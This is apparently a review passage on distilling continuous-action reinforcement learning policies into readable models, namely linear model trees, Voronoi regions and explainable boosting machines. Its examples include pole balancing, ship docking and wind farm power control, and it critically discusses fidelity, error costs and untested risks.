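A threshold tree with a fixed action in each leaf can only approximate a smooth policy in steps. For example, a network might balance a pole by applying a force of −10 times the pole's angle, for angles between −1 and 1. The best tree with two leaves applies a force of 5 when the angle is negative and −5 when it is positive. At an angle of 0.01, the network applies −0.1 but the tree applies −5, so the pole swings past upright and the tree pushes it back just as hard. With n leaves of equal width, the tree's force differs from the network's by up to 10/n, so staying within 0.1 takes 100 leaves.

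*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes measures for this effect in a pole-balancing task. They are the number of leaves, which shows how many levels of force remain, how often the force changes sign, and how far the pole strays from upright. The tree can't hold the pole still as the network does, so the measures are meant to show that the swinging stays within limits.

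### Why small errors can grow

When actions are chosen from a list, the gap between an imitator's performance and the expert's grows at most with the square of the episode's length. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this gap can grow exponentially when actions are continuous, even if the expert is smooth and the system quickly recovers from disturbances by itself. The quadratic bound depends on the assumption that the imitator can learn to match the expert exactly in most states, which is unattainable when actions are real numbers.

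The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. The learner can't tell from the recordings which system it is in. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate either expert.

This result covers smooth imitators that learn only from recordings, without prior knowledge of how the system responds to actions. A tree with constant leaves is not smooth, so the theorem doesn't cover it. But Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that if the system may be unstable, as a balanced pole is, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth in error. Someone extracting rules can usually avoid this problem by querying the network on new states, as DAgger does, but some of the methods described below fit their rules only to recordings of the network's own play.

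### What an error costs

Mean squared error treats an error of a given size as equally bad everywhere. In terms of return, the cost depends on the shape of the Q-value around the best action, a*. The slope is zero at the top of a smooth peak, so for small errors the loss depends on the curvature κ, which measures how sharply the Q-value bends downwards:

Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a) ≈ ½ · κ · (a − a*)²

An error of 0.1 causes a loss of ½ × 2 × 0.01 = 0.01 when κ is 2, and a loss of 1 when κ is 200.

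For example, two equally common states might have these curvatures. If one set of rules is off by 0.3 in the flat state and exact in the steep one, its mean squared error and average loss are both 0.045. If a second set is exact in the flat state and off by 0.1 in the steep one, its mean squared error is lower, at 0.005, but its average loss is 0.5, about 11 times that of the first set.

Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, use this formula to replace an unsafe action with the safe one that loses the least return. Their actions have several components, so the curvature is a matrix, and errors in some directions reduce the return more than errors in others. They show that the approximation is off by at most L/6 times the cube of the error in the action, where L is an upper bound on how fast the curvature changes. With L = 600 and an error of 0.1, the estimated loss of 1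 is correct to within 0.1.

The formula assumes that the network's action is at a smooth peak of the Q-value. If the best action is at the limit of what the machine can do, such as full throttle, the Q-value may still be rising there. The loss is then roughly the slope times the error. With a slope of 5, an error of 0.1 gives a loss of about 0.5.

The distance between two outputs can also exaggerate the difference in their effects. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) includes a pendulum task whose controller outputs a number a between 0 and 4π, which the simulator converts to an action of 3 sin(a). Outputs of 0.5 and 6.78 have the same effect, although their squared distance is about 39. In the same paper, plain imitation was enough to distil a linear policy for mountain car, where small errors matter little, but it was not enough for the pendulum.

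### Linear formulas in the leaves

A linear model tree puts a linear formula in each leaf instead of a constant. A single leaf with the formula −10 × angle would reproduce the network in the pole example exactly.

Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, used such trees to imitate a network's Q-values. The actions still came from a list, but the Q-values are continuous, so this was already a problem of matching numbers. They built one tree per action and played the action with the highest predicted value. On mountain car, where the network's return was −126.4, four kinds of tree gave these results:

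| Tree | Average error in Q-value | Leaves | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5, linear leaves | 0.183 | 240 | −178.7 |
| M5, constant leaves | 0.265 | 780 | −200.0 |
| CART | 0.284 | 1,772 | −157.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.467 | 621 | −154.6 |

Of the four trees, the one built by Liu and colleagues had the largest error and the best return. They explain that the other three gave equal weight to everything the network did during training, including its poor early play, while theirs fitted the later play more closely. Two further methods had much larger errors and played badly, so a large error doesn't help in itself.

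Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, used these trees to approximate a network with continuous actions. The network docks a simulated ship in a model of Trondheim harbour from up to 400 metres away. It receives nine inputs, including the ship's position, speed and distance to the nearest obstacle. Its five outputs are the force and angle of two rotating thrusters at the stern and the force of a third at the bow. Each leaf of the tree has a linear formula for every output. The first tree had 681 leaves, its average errors were between 8 and 9% of each output's range, and it crashed about 3% more often than the network.

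In a second version, described in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) made the tree split first on position and heading, then on obstacles and then on speed. That order resembles the logic of a ship's guidance system. A tree with 312 leaves had errors of 1.3 to 2.2%, and one with 100 leaves had errors of 1.8 to 2.7%, compared with 3.8 to 7.8% for a 467-leaf tree without the fixed order. The network still docked more reliably than the trees, and Gjærum and colleagues consider all three trees too large to understand as a whole.

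Gjærum and colleagues also point out that errors in single outputs are misleading. If a thruster's force is zero, its angle has no effect, so an error of 90 degrees is harmless. At a force of 100 kilonewtons, an error of only 10 degrees adds a sideways push of about 17 kilonewtons, yet the squared error of the harmless mistake is 81 times larger. They therefore also compared the total force and turning moment on the ship, which were very similar for the tree and the network.

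In practice the network steers the ship, and the tree runs alongside to explain the network's actions. To explain an action, the method multiplies each input by its weight in the current leaf and reports each product's share of the total. This leaves out the conditions that led to the leaf, and the shares can change abruptly when the ship's state moves into another leaf. The shares also depend on where each input has its zero. At the berth, the remaining distance is close to zero, so its share is very small even if a slight change in distance would change the formula's output a lot.

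### Regions placed with a value function

Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, replace the tree with a set of centres. Each centre has a linear formula for the action, and the formula of the nearest centre applies. The resulting regions are called Voronoi cells. The method also uses the critic, a second network that learned to estimate Q-values while the policy was training:

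1. Record 100 episodes of the network's play, and start with one region that covers everything.
2. Assign each recorded state to its nearest centre, and fit each region's formula to the network's actions.
3. In each region, set aside the states that lie more than a minimum distance from the centre. Ask the critic for the Q-value of the formula's action in each of these, and keep those with the lowest values.
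4. Group these states with k-means and make the cluster means new centres, up to a set number.
5. Return to step 2, and finish with a round that only fits the formulas.

Deproost and colleagues want new regions where the formulas do worse than the network, but their method selects states with low Q-values, which do not show this. Suppose the network's action and the formula's action both have a Q-value of 2 in one state, while in another the network's has 90 and the formula's 60. The method picks the first state before the second, even though the formula does worse only in the second. Selecting states by the Q-value of the network's action minus that of the formula's would correct this, and the critic can supply both values. The selection is also loose, since it keeps between 50 and 80% of the eligible states, depending on the task.

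The tests compared this with a version that places new centres at random. In SimpleGoal, a point has to cross a square to one corner without entering a pit in the middle. The last task is a two-legged robot. The figures are averages over 20 runs:

| Task | Network's return | Return, critic | Return, random | Regions, critic | Regions, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
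| Mountain car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
| Bipedal Walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

The rules earn nearly the same return as the network on the first three tasks but 28% less on Bipedal Walker. The critic makes no clear difference to the return except on that task. Deproost and colleagues emphasise that their version needs far fewer regions than the random version. But the random version may have added more regions than it needed, and only a comparison with equal numbers of regions would show whether using the critic leads to better placement. They report returns but not how far the rules' actions are from the network's, so the rules' fidelity is unknown.

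### Reading a region

For mountain car, Deproost and colleagues give a set of three rules from a run with a larger minimum distance. Here x is the car's position, v is its velocity, and the borders follow from the published centres.

- IF x ≤ −0.73 THEN force = −8.97x + 30.03v − 6.66
- IF −0.73 < x ≤ −0.37 THEN force = −1.85x + 39.95v − 1.57
- IF x > −0.37 THEN force = 1

These rules are readable. At x = −0.5, the second rule gives a stationary car a force of −0.64, which pushes it left, up the nearer hill. If the car is moving right at 0.03, the force is 0.55, which increases its speed. On the slope to the goal, the third rule applies full force.

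The borders are this simple because velocity in mountain car never exceeds 0.07, while position covers a range of 1.8. Distance to a centre therefore depends almost entirely on position. Measuring velocity in smaller units would make its numbers larger, tilt the borders and change which rule applies.

With more inputs, the border between two centres depends on a weighted sum of all the inputs, as it does for k-means clusters. Bipedal Walker has 24 inputs, so finding the nearest of 117 centres by hand means adding up about 2,800 squared differences. Each region's rule has 24 weights and a constant for each of four motors, so the 117 rules contain about 11,700 numbers. Deproost and colleagues concede that the borders may be too complex to give any insight, and leave describing them to future work.

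A reader could instead treat each centre as a typical situation and its formula as the response. That works if the centre is easy to picture, but a centre is an average of recorded states and may not be a possible state itself. For example, two of the walker's inputs are 1 when the corresponding foot touches the ground and 0 when it doesn't, but either input can be one half at a centre.

*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tree but lets each split use a weighted sum of inputs. The leaves contain linear formulas, and the method merges neighbouring leaves to shorten the list of rules. A reader checks one path of conditions instead of comparing every centre, though each condition can still mix several inputs.

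### A wind farm's power setpoint

*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) extracts a policy for how much power an offshore wind farm should deliver. The farm sells its forecast output a day ahead. The grid operator then settles the difference between actual and scheduled output for each quarter-hour at an imbalance price, which can be negative when the grid has too much power.

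Suppose the schedule is 200 megawatts, the wind allows 240 and the price is −€100 per megawatt-hour. Delivering 240 for the whole quarter-hour puts 10 megawatt-hours too many on the grid and costs €1,000. Cutting output to 150 leaves the farm 12.5 megawatt-hours short and earns €1,250. Choosing the output is difficult because the price becomes known only afterwards, and a large farm's own actions can change it.

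The simulator combines data from the Belgian grid with measurements from Norther, a 370-megawatt farm, for 2022 and 2023. For each minute, it applies the chosen setpoint, limits output to what the wind and the farm's operator allow, and calculates the grid's remaining imbalance. It then determines which reserves the grid operator would activate and calculates the price with the Belgian formula.

The original policy is a neural network trained with soft actor-critic, a method that rewards some randomness to encourage exploration. The policy's action is the deviation from the schedule. It has five inputs: the latest price estimate, a forecast of the grid's imbalance, the farm's accumulated deviation in the current quarter-hour, an estimate of the farm's forecast error, and the minute.

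The readable model is an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions:

action = constant + Σ fᵢ(zᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Each fᵢ is a curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of inputs. Shallow trees build these functions in small steps, so each step amounts to a rule such as "if the price estimate is in this range, lower the setpoint by this much". All the contributions apply at once, whereas only one leaf of a decision tree applies to a given input.

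The full model has five curves and ten heat maps. Bruninx and colleagues cut it to one curve and six heat maps that a market expert could justify. For example, they replaced a term that raised the setpoint whenever the accumulated deviation was positive, because that term would prolong forecast errors regardless of what the grid needed. These changes make the controller easier to defend but may hide something the network actually does.

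### Weighting errors by profit

Ordinary distillation minimises the squared error between the two policies' actions. The new method multiplies each squared error by a weight that rises with profit. To calculate the weight, Bruninx and colleagues subtract what a simple price-threshold controller would have earned in each quarter-hour from the network's profit, cap extreme values, rescale the differences to between −1 and 1, and apply an exponential. If the weight is e to the power of the rescaled difference, records with the highest value count about 7.4 times as much as those with the lowest.

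They trained on the first 18 months and tested on the last six. R² is 1 for perfect agreement with the network and 0 for a model that always gives the average action. Costs are in euros per megawatt of capacity per quarter-hour:

| Controller | R² | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 3.22 |
| Price threshold | – | 1.47 |
| Decision tree, depth 2 | 0.38 | 1.21 |
| Decision tree, depth 3 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
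| Full boosting machine | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Expert version | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Expert version, weighted by profit | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Neural network | 1 | 0.21 |

Weighting reduced the cost by 8% without changing R², which is consistent with the argument that squared error doesn't capture what matters. For the whole farm, this saves about €18 per quarter-hour, or about €650,000 a year. But the comparison covers only one six-month period and doesn't report variation between training runs. The full model, fitted without weighting, did considerably better than the weighted expert version, so restricting the model to terms that experts could justify raised the cost by more than weighting reduced it.

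None of the readable models is very faithful. The expert versions' average error is 19% of capacity, or about 70 megawatts. Even LightGBM, an unreadable model, reached an R² of only 0.72. The decision trees had at most eight leaves, so a larger tree might have been more faithful.

Profit is also an imperfect guide to the cost of an error. If the farm doesn't move the price, delivering 10 megawatts too many for one minute costs €10 at a price of −€60 and €100 at −€600. Yet if the network and the threshold controller both cut output fully at −€600, the network earns no extra profit, so the record gets only a middling weight. Bruninx and colleagues mention the critic's Q-values as another possible source of weights. Weighting by profit also gives the least influence to periods when the network did badly, though someone looking for its faults would most want the rules to describe those periods.

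### What an operator would see

The threshold controller cuts output when the price estimate falls below −€186, delivers as much as possible above €230, and otherwise follows the schedule. The boosting machine's price curve has the same general shape, but the machine lowers the setpoint even at slightly positive prices, and especially sharply between −€200 and −€150.

Bruninx and colleagues expected the strongest response at the lowest prices. They found that the final price was more likely to be negative when the estimate was in this range, perhaps because other companies' controllers had not yet reacted. The original network also responds sharply there, so the curve does reflect something about the network.

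One heat map shows that the controller responds weakly to the forecast imbalance early in the quarter-hour and more strongly later. An early overreaction could turn a surplus into a shortage and make the farm's earlier cuts unprofitable. Another chart lists the contributions to a single decision in order. In one example, they add up to a cut of 35.2 megawatts. The price is the main reason for the cut, and several other terms partly offset it. Nobody has yet tested whether operators can use these charts to predict or correct the controller.

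### What simulation leaves untested

The wind farm controller has not run on a real farm. The simulator calculates how the farm's output changes the price, but it takes the rest of the market from historical data, so other companies cannot respond to the new controller. If many farms adopted similar rules, they could all cut output at once and turn a surplus into a shortage.

The docking simulator leaves out wind and waves, although Gjærum and colleagues note that disturbances affect a ship most at the low speeds used for docking. A tree that matches the network's output in calm water may not match it when a gust pushes the ship into positions that the recordings don't cover.

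Sudden changes between rules are another risk for real machines. At x = −0.37, the second mountain car rule applies a force of −0.88 to a stationary car, and the third applies a force of 1. A slightly noisy position sensor could make the controller switch between them many times a second. This could wear out a real motor, but the simulation does not model wear, so the return would not reflect it.
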